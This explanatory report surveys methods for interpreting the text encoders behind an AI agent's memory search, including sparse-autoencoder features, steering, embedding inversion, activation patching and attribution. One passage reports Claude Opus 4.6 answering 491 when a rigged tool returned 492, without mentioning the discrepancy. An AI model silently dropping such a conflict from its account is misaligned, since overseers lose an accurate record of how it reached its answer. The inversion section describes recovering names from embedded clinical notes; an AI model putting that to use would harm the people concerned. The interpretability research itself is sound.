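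Some methods divide a score between pairs of words. Opitz and colleagues describe one whose shares add up to exactly the predicted score, but the encoder needs further training. An approximate version works on any encoder without that training. For the peanut note, such a method might assign part of the score to the pair "cook" and "peanuts", but it would not identify the idea that connects them.

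### What the search loses

One way to measure how much the features leave out is to rebuild every embedding from its features and run the search again. Kang and colleagues did this with BGE, a widely used encoder. They thought that an ordinary SAE would preserve the wrong things, since squared error treats each embedding separately while a search depends on how queries and documents lie relative to one another. They added a second loss, which turns the scores of a query's relevant documents into probabilities,

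$$P(q, d) = \frac{e^{q \cdot d}}{\sum_{d'} e^{q \cdot d'}}$$

and penalizes any difference between the probabilities before and after rebuilding. The SAE can then make errors that don't affect the comparison between documents at little cost. With 128 active features, searching directly on the features scored 0.331 with the extra loss and 0.276 without it.

These scores are mean reciprocal ranks (MRR). A query scores 1 if the first correct result is at the top of the list, ½ if it is second, ⅓ if it is third, and so on. The MRR is the average over all queries. The table shows the scores for rebuilt embeddings and the share of the original score that remains.

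| Encoder and test | Original MRR | Rebuilt, 32 active features | Rebuilt, 128 active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE, web passages (MS MARCO) | 0.361 | 0.298 (83%) | 0.346 (96%) |
| BGE, other search tasks (BEIR) | 0.370 | 0.255 (69%) | 0.341 (92%) |
| SimLM, web passages (MS MARCO) | 0.411 | 0.328 (80%) | 0.371 (90%) |

Park and colleagues, who ran the SimLM tests, found that with 32 features, 96.4 percent of correct passages were still among the first 1,000 results, compared with 98.6 percent originally. The losses were much larger at the top of the ranking, which an agent that retrieves five memories depends on.

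Allowing more active features reduces the loss in MRR but makes each feature harder to read. In Park and colleagues' odd-one-out test, accuracy fell from 86 percent with 32 active features to 76 percent with 128. They wrote their descriptions for the 32-feature version, which is the most readable but loses a fifth of SimLM's MRR.

Kang and colleagues trained their SAE on web passages, and it did worse on the other kinds of text in BEIR. This is a further problem for agent memory, because notes about a user's friends and habits don't look much like web passages either. A researcher would probably have to train a new SAE on similar notes, and a personal store may hold too few for that.

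### Predicting a ranking from descriptions

Park and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the descriptions help people. Six graduate students in machine learning saw descriptions of a passage's active features, along with how strongly each feature was active, and tried to identify the passage among ten. They were right 94.3 percent of the time over 600 passages. But the other nine passages were random, so a general idea of the subject would often have been enough.

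The students also predicted which of two passages SimLM had ranked higher for a query, using the text and features of all three. They were right 90.3 percent of the time when both passages were correct answers and in the first 1,000 results. The hardest condition to guess paired a wrong passage that SimLM had retrieved with a correct one it had missed. Someone who chose the better answer would do badly here, but the students were right 92.1 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the descriptions carry information about the encoder's mistakes. The evidence would be stronger if the study had reported results for a comparison group that saw the passages without the features.

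Before showing the features to the students, Park and colleagues reweighted them to reduce the strength of those active in many passages. In a passage about prices in the 1960s, the strongest feature before reweighting was "Definitions and concept distinctions in text", at 4.94. Reweighting cut it to zero and raised "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" from 0.90 to 5.80. The reweighted list is much easier to read and can help people recognize the passage. But SimLM does not compute its scores from the reweighted strengths, so the list can be a misleading guide to how much each feature contributed to the passage's score.

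The descriptions can also show why a search failed. For the query "which pathogen depends on living cells", SimLM ranked a passage about the immune system near the top and missed the correct passage, which was about viruses. The query shared an immune-system feature with the wrong passage but lacked the correct passage's feature for viruses that need host cells. A developer who saw this in an agent's memory would know that the encoder's vector for the query was missing the relevant idea.

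Park and colleagues then built a search engine that uses the features instead of the embeddings. It indexes each passage by its strongest features, as a keyword search engine indexes passages by their words, and scores a passage by summing over the features it shares with the query. The score has no cross terms or reconstruction errors, so a list of the shared features explains it completely. The larger version reached an MRR of 0.368, about twice the 0.183 of ordinary keyword matching but below SimLM's 0.411. Its index took up 1.27 gigabytes, compared with 26 for SimLM's.

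Such an engine avoids the difficulty of explaining an encoder but loses about a tenth of the MRR. The explanation applies only to the new engine, so a researcher who wants to know why an existing agent retrieved a memory through SimLM still has to account for everything the shared features leave out.

### Changing the search by changing features

If a feature represents an idea that the search uses, changing the feature's strength should change the results predictably. *Steering semantic search with interpretable features from sparse autoencoders*, by Ye, O'Neill and colleagues, was among the first papers to apply this test to text embeddings.

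Kang and colleagues used queries with two possible readings, such as one about the primary focus of a university education. When they strengthened a feature labelled "employment, salary, wages, jobs, bonuses", the number of results about jobs in the top five rose from two to three. Strengthening a feature about growth and learning raised the number of results for that reading from three to five. With a second encoder, they used a query about what determines the success of rehabilitation therapy, and strengthening a feature for "energy, transformation, healing, vitality, balance" left the number of matching results at zero.

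Kang and colleagues also ran a larger test. In each correct document, they strengthened the feature that the query activated most, and at the highest setting the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) reached 1.0. They used the answer key to decide which documents to change, so the result shows only that strengthening a feature enough can bring a document to the top. They describe the relationship between features and results as correlational, not causal.

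Shin and Kim removed features from the query. In one example, they searched for "The record for the longest jump was broken during the Olympic trials" and set a feature for jumping to zero. Results about running and other Olympic records replaced ones about the long jump and ski jumping. One sentence about the holder of the long jump record stayed in fourth place, so removing the feature did not entirely remove the subject. The paper illustrates steering with a few such cases and does not measure how often it works. In each case, the SAE's reconstruction also changed the query's vector, which may account for part of the difference in results.

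Steering could be useful to someone who runs an agent, for example to stop it from retrieving notes about passwords. But the surviving long jump record suggests that switching off one feature would not reliably prevent this.

### Meanings that a plain SAE may miss

Cai and colleagues suspect that some of the meaning behind a score never appears among an SAE's readable features. A document may be relevant because of what someone could use it for, or because of a question it answers, without stating either. Their method, Xetrieval, tries to expose these unstated meanings.

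For each of about 12,000 training documents, a language model wrote a summary, a description of the document's purpose, and a list of questions it answers. The frozen encoder, e5-large, embedded all three. Cai and colleagues then trained three small networks to predict these embeddings from the original document's embedding, so they can explain a new score without having a language model write anything. They trained an SAE on all the kinds of embedding together. An explanation lists the features active in both the query's embedding and at least one of the document's four embeddings (its own and the three predicted ones).

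In one example, a question about Marx's theory of profit retrieved a passage about surplus value. A plain SAE found two shared features, described as "Economic theory explanations with conceptual frameworks" and "Detailed explanations of concepts". Xetrieval found "Capitalist employment and wage labor", "Surplus value and capitalist profit", and "Prices, wages, and income distribution". The last two were active only in the predicted embeddings.

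Cai and colleagues argue that a feature can affect the score even when the SAE gives it a strength of zero in the document, because the document's embedding can still extend along that feature's direction. The peanut note, for example, has zero strength for cooking, but because food allergies and cooking overlap, it extends $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ along the cooking direction. Multiplying this by the query's cooking strength of 0.3 gives 0.054, which is exactly the cross term, so a method would be right to list cooking as a reason for the score.

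To test their explanations, they edited the original document embeddings. *Erasing* a set of features removes the part of the embedding that lies along their directions, and *retaining* the set removes everything else. They rescaled the edited embedding to length 1 and compared it with the unchanged query. In the peanut example, erasing Dana lowers the cosine from 0.52 to 0.07, and retaining only Dana raises it to 0.94, because this removes the parts of the memory that don't match the query.

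Across seven datasets, including scientific questions, dialogue, news and arguments, erasing Xetrieval's features lowered the similarity and retaining them raised it. Both effects were larger on average than with the same number of features from a plain SAE. Features active only in the document tended to have the opposite effect. These results show that the selected directions affect the similarity and, unlike a good description, do not depend on a language model's judgment.

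Xetrieval gives weaker support to the idea that plain SAEs miss these meanings. To equalize the number of features, the comparison used Xetrieval's strongest shared features from a longer list but all of the plain SAE's, and this alone could explain some of the advantage. Cai and colleagues also trained their dictionary on about 85,000 documents, roughly a hundredth of the number that Park and colleagues used, so the vague labels in the Marx example might come from too little training data. A plain SAE trained on millions of documents would make the comparison fairer.

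The predicted embeddings also improved search. When Cai and colleagues added similarities from the predicted embeddings to the original score, e5-large's average on a standard measure of ranking quality rose from 61.5 to 64.2. Because the predicted embeddings change the ranking, they do more than restate what the encoder already does, so an explanation based on them needs to be checked against the original embedding, as the erasing test does.

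### Reading a vector as words or as text

A simpler way to read a vector is to turn it back into words. Many encoders were built from a language model such as BERT, whose last layer, the language modeling head, converts an internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *What Are You Token About?* (Ram, Bezalel and colleagues, 2023) applied this head to the finished embeddings of queries and passages. The highest-scoring tokens were informative about the text's content, though nobody had trained the embeddings to be readable this way.

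The method also helped explain some failures. Encoders often have trouble with rare names, and Ram and colleagues found that this tended to happen when the names' tokens were missing from the projection. Adding information about the missing words to the embeddings improved the search. If "Dana" were missing from the projection of the peanut note, a developer would have reason to expect trouble with questions about her.

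However, a vocabulary is a limited set of labels that has no token for "food allergies of friends" and splits uncommon names into fragments. *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Formal, Louis and colleagues, 2026) compared two search models trained on the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B. One represented texts by vocabulary tokens and the other by the features of an existing SAE. The SAE version did better on searches in many languages and in unfamiliar subject areas, probably because a feature can respond to the same idea in any language. Projecting an embedding onto the vocabulary also requires a head that fits the embedding. EmbeddingGemma 2, for example, applies a new linear map at the end, so the original head cannot convert its vectors.

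Inversion is the attempt to recover a whole text from its embedding. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to guess the text behind an embedding. Their system repeatedly embeds its guess, compares the result with the target embedding, and revises the guess to bring the two closer. It recovered 92 percent of 32-token texts word for word, but longer texts were much harder to reproduce exactly. It could also recover people's full names from embedded clinical notes.

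That system needs a separate inversion model for each encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents a method that doesn't, and that works on any encoder an attacker can run. It aims to recover the text's main content, not its exact wording.

Inversion gives the best evidence of how much an embedding contains, but it explains little about search results. Recovering "Dana cannot eat peanuts" from its vector proves that the word "cannot" left some trace there, but not that the trace affects the score. "Dana loves peanuts" might rank just as highly for the same query. A researcher with access to an agent's memory store can usually read the original text anyway. Inversion matters more when users delete memories, which DeChant wants them to be able to do. If a system erases the text of a short memory but keeps its embedding, someone may still be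 able to recover the text.

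## Can the computation inside an encoder be traced?

Features describe a finished embedding but not how the encoder produced it. To explain the computation, a researcher has to find which parts of the network respond to a property of the text and how they change the similarity score. The best-studied example is TAS-B, a small search encoder from 2021, and the main method is activation patching.

### Patching an encoder

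Each of TAS-B's six layers contains 12 attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The heads and the MLP add their outputs to a running total for each token, and later layers take this total as input. Like the encoders discussed so far, TAS-B is a *bi-encoder*, which means that it embeds the query and the document separately. The document's relevance score is the dot product of the two vectors.

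Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) adapted activation patching to this kind of network in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*. They began with a rule from search engine theory that if two documents have the same length, the one that contains a query word more often should score higher. For the query "average snowfall nyc", they made two versions of a document about New York's weather. One ends with an extra "snowfall" and the other with the filler word "a", so they have the same length and differ only in that word. The experiment then takes three runs.

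1. Run the encoder on the filler version and record its score, $s_{\text{filler}}$.
2. Run it on the version with the extra query word, record the score $s_{\text{word}}$, and save the output of every attention head.
3. Run it on the filler version again, but replace one head's output with the saved output from the second run. The later layers continue from the altered values and produce a new score, $s_{\text{patched}}$.

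The impact of the patch is the share of the difference that it restores:

$$\text{impact} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{filler}}}{s_{\text{word}} - s_{\text{filler}}}$$

Suppose the three scores are 100, 104 and 103. The impact is 3/4, so changing this head's output alone produced three quarters of the extra word's effect. An impact of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and a negative impact means it lowered the score. The researcher repeats the third run for each of the 72 heads, and can also patch the values of a single token at a given layer.

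TAS-B embeds the query separately, so the query's vector $q$ is the same in all three runs. The numerator is therefore $q \cdot (d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{filler}})$, where each $d$ is a document vector. A patch could move the document's vector a long way and still have no measured effect, if the movement were at right angles to $q$. The same head might have a large effect for a different query.

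Researchers usually measure the effect of patching a generative model by the change in its next-token prediction. In *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, Liu, Mao and Wen (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether a document answered a query, and measured how far each patch moved the model's output from "no" toward "yes". An encoder outputs an embedding rather than an answer, so the researcher must choose a query to compare it with before measuring a patch's effect.

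In a generative model, a token's internal values depend only on that token and the ones before it. Adding "snowfall" to the end of a document therefore leaves the values of all the earlier tokens unchanged, and patching them would have no effect. In TAS-B, each token's values depend on the whole document, so the added word can change values throughout. Chen and colleagues found that part of its effect passed through occurrences of the word that were already in the document.

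An encoder has to combine its tokens' vectors into one, a step called pooling. TAS-B uses the final vector of CLS, a special token at the start of the text. Chen and colleagues observed that information about word frequency moved to this token in the last two layers, which it had to do to affect the score. EmbeddingGemma 2 instead averages all the tokens' final vectors, so information doesn't have to collect in one place, and a researcher may have to look for it at every position up to the last layer.

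### Heads that respond to a repeated word

Chen and colleagues started with about 6,800 queries from MS MARCO and the 100 highest-ranked documents for each. They kept the 100 queries for which the extra word changed the scores most. This gave them a strong signal to trace, but it also means their results describe unusually sensitive queries.

Four of the 72 heads stood out: 0.9 (head 9 in layer 0), 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8. Patching all four restored more than the full effect of the extra word, and disabling them lowered performance substantially. Heads 0.9 and 1.6 mostly linked the added word to its other occurrences, which could be a way of counting it. Heads 2.3 and 3.8 did not. Chen and colleagues suggest that these two heads combine the count with other evidence of relevance, but did not test this connection between the two pairs.

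The four heads had a large effect on the top tenth of documents for each query and almost none on the bottom tenth. They seem to amplify signs of relevance already present.

Two replications in 2025 narrowed the finding. In *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025) found the same four heads when they added the word to the end of English documents. When they put it at the beginning, most heads had an impact close to zero, and three of the original four had the lowest impacts. No heads stood out in Spanish or Chinese, perhaps because TAS-B was trained mainly on English.

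Savolainen and colleagues also looked for heads that respond to document length. According to search theory, adding irrelevant words to a document shouldn't raise its score, but adding one such word did not consistently lower TAS-B's scores. They got a clear drop only after doubling each document's length by repeatedly adding the word "guantanamo". Information about length appeared at the CLS token in the later layers, but they could not trace it to a small group of heads.

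van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, discovered an error in the original code, which had put the filler word in the wrong place. With the error corrected, head 3.8 dropped out and three heads remained. These three had a negative impact when the extra word came at the beginning of the document. The heads therefore don't simply count words, since the position of the same word can reverse their effect.

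Van Marken and Petcu also added the query word repeatedly. Contrary to the rule, another copy lowered the score in about 8 percent of document pairs when one copy had already been added, and in 39 percent when ten had. They left these pairs out and found that heads 0.9 and 1.6 still mattered in the rest, along with two new ones, 1.0 and 1.9. As copies were added, the average impact of each pair of heads rose quickly at first and then more slowly, which they interpret as the diminishing returns recommended in search theory. But impact is a share of the difference between two scores, and this difference shrinks as copies accumulate, so the impact could grow even if a head's effect on the score stayed the same.

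*MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Python package for patching search models and demonstrated it on a broader sample of 1,000 texts. In a bi-encoder, adding a query word had small effects across many heads, and no single head dominated. They note that this makes some sense because a bi-encoder never compares the words of the query and the document directly. Chen and colleagues may have found a more concentrated effect in their study partly because they chose sensitive queries.

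Even a complete account of word frequency would explain little about a typical agent's memory search. Notes in a memory store are often a sentence or two long, so they rarely repeat a word. "Dana cannot eat peanuts" contains "Dana" once, as does a note about her move to Lyon. To explain why an encoder ranks the peanut note higher for a question about cooking, a researcher would have to trace how the encoder connects cooking with food allergies. None of these studies traces such a connection in a bi-encoder.

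### A keyword formula inside a cross-encoder

BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, scores a document by the query words it contains. Rare words add more to the score, each further repetition of a word adds less, and the formula adjusts for the document's length. In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) found a similar calculation in a 12-layer MiniLM *cross-encoder*, a network that reads the query and the document together as one text and outputs only a score.

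They used path patching, which tests one direct connection at a time. It lets a change in one part of the network reach a chosen later part while everything else stays fixed. Working backward from the score, they found three groups of heads:

- Thirteen heads in layers 0 to 8 link each query word to the same word, or a similar one, in the document.
- Two heads in layers 8 and 9 spread information about the rarer query words among the other query words.
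- Four heads in layer 10 collect the results, and three of them draw more heavily on the rarer query words.

The encoder uses almost the same attention heads for exact and approximate matches. For a query about Quebec, Lu and colleagues could add either "Quebec" or "Toronto" to a sentence about the city. Across many documents, the heads' impacts for the two kinds of addition had a correlation of 0.9996. Ordinary BM25 would not count "Toronto" as a match, because it only matches exact terms.

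The network's embedding matrix, the table that gives each token its starting vector, stores information about how rare words are. Lu and colleagues split this table into components and found that the largest had a correlation of −0.71 with word rarity. For the query "computer science department number", they edited this component to encode "computer" as rarer and measured the effect on a document that only repeated that word. Over most of the range, larger edits raised the document's score more, so the network does use this component.

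To test this account, Lu and colleagues tried to predict the cross-encoder's scores using only the stored rarity of each query word and the attention from the 13 matching heads. Across 12 datasets, the predictions had a median correlation of 0.84 with the real scores, compared with 0.46 for BM25. That is about 71 percent of the variance, which is high for such a simple formula. However, they fitted separate weights for each query length, using data from the same 12 datasets. The result shows that word rarity and the attention from these heads are informative, but it does not show that one fixed formula describes the network.

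The comparison of ranking quality is less convincing. On average, the simple formula's rankings scored 88 percent as high as the cross-encoder's. But BM25's rankings scored slightly higher than the cross-encoder's, even though its individual scores were much less similar to the cross-encoder's than the formula's were. Each test involved only ten documents, which BM25 had chosen. Two methods can evidently do about equally well on this test while computing different things.

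Lu and colleagues didn't analyze the MLPs, which they list as one possible source of the missing variance. *Reverse-Engineering the Retrieval Process in GenIR Models* (Reusch and Belinkov, 2025) found that MLPs were important in a different kind of search model, which generates a document's identification number directly. The MLPs in that model contributed most in the early and late layers.

The finding applies to an agent's encoder only by analogy. The cross-encoder's 13 matching heads compare words in the query with words in the document, whereas a bi-encoder computes a memory's vector before there is a query. The bi-encoder may still store something similar, for instance by giving rare words more influence on the vector, but this would need a separate study. A cross-encoder also can't replace the encoder in a large memory store, because it produces no vector to save. Comparing 10,000 memories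 with 1,000 queries would take 10 million runs of a cross-encoder but 11,000 of a bi-encoder, so developers typically use cross-encoders to rerank a short list.

### Dividing a score between pairs of words

Dividing a similarity score between pairs of words, known as token-pair attribution, skips the internal steps. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, by Moeller and colleagues (2023), presents the exact method. It needs a reference input $r$ that has a score of zero with every text. The method moves from $r$ to the actual text in many small steps and adds up how much each token shifts the embedding $e$ along the way. For a query $a$ and a memory $b$, this gives

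$$e(a) = e(r) + \sum_i u_i, \qquad e(b) = e(r) + \sum_j v_j$$

where $u_i$ is the shift from token $i$ of the query and $v_j$ the shift from token $j$ of the memory. Rearranging and multiplying gives

$$\sum_{i,j} u_i \cdot v_j = e(a) \cdot e(b) - e(a) \cdot e(r) - e(r) \cdot e(b) + e(r) \cdot e(r)$$

The last three terms are zero because they involve the reference, so the products $u_i \cdot v_j$ add up to the similarity score. In one example with a score of 0.82, using 500 steps left an error of about 0.001.

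Ordinary encoders have no such reference input, so the exact method requires further training. Opitz and colleagues report that the shares from the approximate version agree reasonably well with the exact ones.

Suppose that the question "What should I cook for Dana?" has a score of 0.52 with the peanut note. Leaving out the less important query words, the method might produce these shares (the numbers are invented):

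| Query word | Dana | cannot | eat | peanuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cook | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Dana | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The shares add up to 0.52, and most of the score comes from the match between "Dana" and "Dana". The encoder may still take "cannot" into account. In Moeller and colleagues' example, the shares belong to the tokens' vectors at layer nine, not to the original words. Each vector could have absorbed information from its neighbors many times by then, so some of the 0.10 for "cook" and "eat" could depend on "cannot".

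Removing "eat" from the note might not lower the score by 0.11, the sum of its column, because the other words' vectors would change too. The table also can't show which heads linked "cook" to "peanuts", or whether the encoder would make the same link in another sentence. It describes one score, while patching can in principle identify a mechanism that works across many.

Another method, BiLRP, produces a similar table by working backward. It splits each number in an embedding among the inputs to the layer that produced it, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the text. It does this for both texts, multiplies their shares, and adds up the products. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, by Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), adapts the splitting rules to Transformers.

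Such methods are difficult to check because nobody knows the correct shares for a real encoder. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) therefore tested BiLRP on a toy problem. The researchers wrote a similarity function by hand, so that they knew the right explanation, and trained a neural network to copy it exactly. BiLRP came closer to the right explanation than three simple alternatives. This is encouraging, but the toy function is much simpler than an encoder trained on millions of texts.

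### How complete these accounts are

Researchers often test a proposed mechanism, or *circuit*, by replacing the signals outside it and checking whether the network's output stays the same. They call this *faithfulness*. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, examined whether the more faithful of two equal-sized circuits also reproduces the full model's answers more often on new prompts.

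One study compared circuits found by four automated methods on four language-model tasks. The worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method. In a separate test with edited circuits for comparing years, the error rate was 4.4 percent when the replacement signals came from other prompts and 53.4 percent when they were zeros.

Geng and colleagues think the replacements cause part of the problem by putting the circuit in conditions that would never occur in the intact model. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected errors, the preference reversed in 96. Their own measure of behavior also replaces signals outside the circuit, so it is an imperfect standard too.

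They did not study search encoders, but the encoder studies use similar replacements. Lu and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 13 matching heads with averages, and the average score of documents with a repeated query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4. The heads may well be essential, but the replacement also gave the rest of the network unusual inputs, which could have lowered the score. Replacing 13 other heads in the same way would help separate these explanations. The prediction test avoids the problem because its measurements come from the intact network.

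None of these studies reverse-engineers a whole encoder, and none traces the internal steps of a recent leading model such as Qwen3-Embedding or Harrier. The detailed work on bi-encoders is mostly about one six-layer network and how it responds to added words. The cross-encoder study explains more of its network's behavior, but that network doesn't produce embeddings. Token-pair attribution works on many encoders but doesn't explain their internal steps.

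Experiments take less compute on a small encoder. Patching each of TAS-B's 72 heads for 10,000 document pairs takes 720,000 short runs, while Liu and colleagues limited themselves to 100 queries per dataset because running an eight-billion-parameter model takes so much compute. TAS-B's small size also made it easier for other researchers to repeat the experiments and find the coding error. But after three studies, the role of head 3.8 in registering one extra word is still in doubt.

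## Are generative models harder to interpret?

Small encoders have been hard to explain, but we can't tell from that whether generative models are harder. To find out, a study would have to apply the same method to both kinds of network. The closest attempt so far compares the features that SAEs find in each.

### Comparing the features

The 2024 workshop paper *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* reports higher interpretability scores for features of text embeddings than for features of language-model activations, the internal values the model computes for each token at each layer. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, the same four researchers (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explain how they scored the embedding features. They embedded the abstracts of about 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine learning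 papers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, then trained separate sparse autoencoders on the two sets of embeddings.

GPT-4o labelled each feature using the five abstracts that activated it most and some that didn't activate it. GPT-4o mini then used the label to judge six abstracts, three of which activated the feature. It rated them one at a time, with a confidence from −1 (certainly inactive) to 1 (certainly active). A feature's score is the correlation between these ratings and the correct answers.

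Suppose GPT-4o mini is fully confident every time but wrong about one of the inactive abstracts. Its ratings are (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1), the correct answers are (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1), and the correlation is

$$r = \frac{2/3}{\sqrt{8/9}} \approx 0.71$$

The median score was between 0.65 and 0.71 for machine learning, depending on SAE size, and between 0.85 and 0.98 for astrophysics. The typical machine learning feature therefore scored about what it would with one confident mistake in six predictions.

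The encoder and graders were the same for both subjects, so changing the subject alone moved the median by at least 0.14. Smaller SAEs also scored higher, which O'Neill and colleagues attribute to coarser features that are easier to identify. A difference between embeddings and language models could therefore come from the texts or the size of the SAE as easily as from the networks.

An embedding feature also applies to a whole abstract, which the grader reads, whereas a language-model feature can be active at a single token and may reflect what the model is about to write. For example, a grader can check "this abstract is about star formation" much more easily than "the list needs one more item here".

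A finished embedding is also the encoder's output, whereas the activations come from the middle of a computation. A fairer test would compare the middle layers of an encoder such as Qwen3-Embedding with those of the Qwen3 language model it was built from, using the same texts, SAE size and graders. If the encoder's middle layers were no easier to interpret, the advantage would apply only to finished embeddings, not to encoders in general. The workshop result still supports the view that an embedding is easier to label, which is useful because the search uses only the encoder's embeddings.

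### What generation adds

A generative model runs once for every token it writes. If $x$ is the prompt, including any retrieved memories, and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each factor depends on every token already written, so small errors in an explanation can build up. If a researcher's account of the model predicts each token correctly 99 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it predicts an entire 500-token reply correctly only 0.7 percent of the time. Most purposes don't require predicting every token. For example, Dana's host needs to know whether the assistant will suggest satay, not how it will phrase the recipe.

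Explaining a reply that a model has already generated is easier than predicting what it might have done instead. Later tokens don't affect the activations of earlier ones, so a researcher can run the saved conversation through the model once and recover the activations behind every token, apart from small rounding differences. Random sampling and repeated passes mainly make the prediction harder.

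Even with a complete record, the cause of a reply may lie far back in the conversation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Its activations suggested that it had calculated 491 before it used the tool and relied on that earlier result. Someone who examined only how the model processed the tool's output would have missed the main source of the answer.

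Interventions on generative models are also less predictable than interventions on the embeddings used in a search. For 50 queries in each subject, O'Neill and colleagues raised one feature of the query's embedding and lowered another, then had a language model identify the changes from the search results. The model was about 20 percent more accurate than it was when another model had rewritten the query in words, comparing edits that stayed equally similar to the original query.

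A change inside a generative model has to affect the remaining layers and then the tokens that follow. Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet about a carrot with a line ending in "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered its activations at the end of the first line to make it plan for "mouse" instead. This worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. The two success rates measure different things, but only the second depended on text the model had yet to write.

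### Tracing circuits in language models

Research on language models has nevertheless traced links between ideas inside a model, which none of the encoder studies did. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers at Anthropic, the company Amodei leads, traced a path from a feature for Dallas to one for Texas, and from there to "Austin".

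They use circuit tracing, which produces an *attribution graph*, an estimate of how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular completion. For the rigged tool, the graph showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91, from the model's own calculation, outweighed one for numbers ending in 92, from the tool. Language models have yielded these results despite their much greater size, probably in part because far more people and money have gone into studying them.

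Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and that he expected a model to contain millions. Anthropic had identified over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he thought even a small model might represent a billion or more concepts. By those figures, researchers had found at most about 3 percent of the concepts, although there is no agreed way to count them. Each attribution graph explains only one completion, so a researcher who wants a general account of the model has to compare many graphs.

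*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is the table of derivatives that records how small changes in a function's inputs affect its outputs. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens finds the concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize" by measuring an activation's causal effect on the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts.

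These concepts occupy a band of intermediate layers, according to the summary in Dehaene and Naccache's *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues compare the concepts to a "global workspace", which in one theory is the part of the brain's activity that people can report and reason with. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts this part with automatic processing, such as the processing that adjusts a reader's posture.

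The division can matter to interpretability researchers even if they don't accept the comparison with consciousness. If most of a language model's processing happens outside this set of concepts, a list of what the model is ready to output could leave out much of what determines its behavior. The averaging is also a limitation because a concept's usual effect may differ from its effect in the conversation being studied.

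### Describing activations in words

Another approach is to give the activations of the model under study (the *target*) to a language model (the *verbalizer*) that describes them in ordinary sentences. Fluent descriptions are easy to produce, so researchers need a way to tell whether a description contains anything the verbalizer couldn't have produced without the activations.

*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods. Patchscopes inserts one token's activation into a prompt, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions about the activations of a whole text. The test questions were about facts such as a country's currency. As a control, a copy of the same model received the original text instead of the activations. The table shows the share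 of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of fact.

| What the answering model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, with training (LIT) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| One token's activation (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| The original text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average, neither method did better than answering the questions from the text itself. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. With activations from the whole text, this was as accurate as LIT. Finally, they built a test to distinguish the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, and found that the descriptions often reflected the verbalizer's.

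For the household assistant, a verbalizer might write that the reader "is thinking about Dana's peanut allergy". But the verbalizer could have recovered the words of the memory from the activation and added a plausible guess. It would then write the same description whether or not the reader was about to suggest satay.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced, try to tie the description more closely to the activation. A verbalizer describes the activation, and a second model, the *reconstructor*, has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the target. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, trains the verbalizer to write descriptions that make the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ close to the original $h$. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

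$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always using the average. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A verbalizer could in principle reach a high FVE by using a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. But they found many false statements in the descriptions. For example, a description of a text about Korean history might get the subject right but name a source that the text never mentions. Claims were more often correct when they described the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several tokens.

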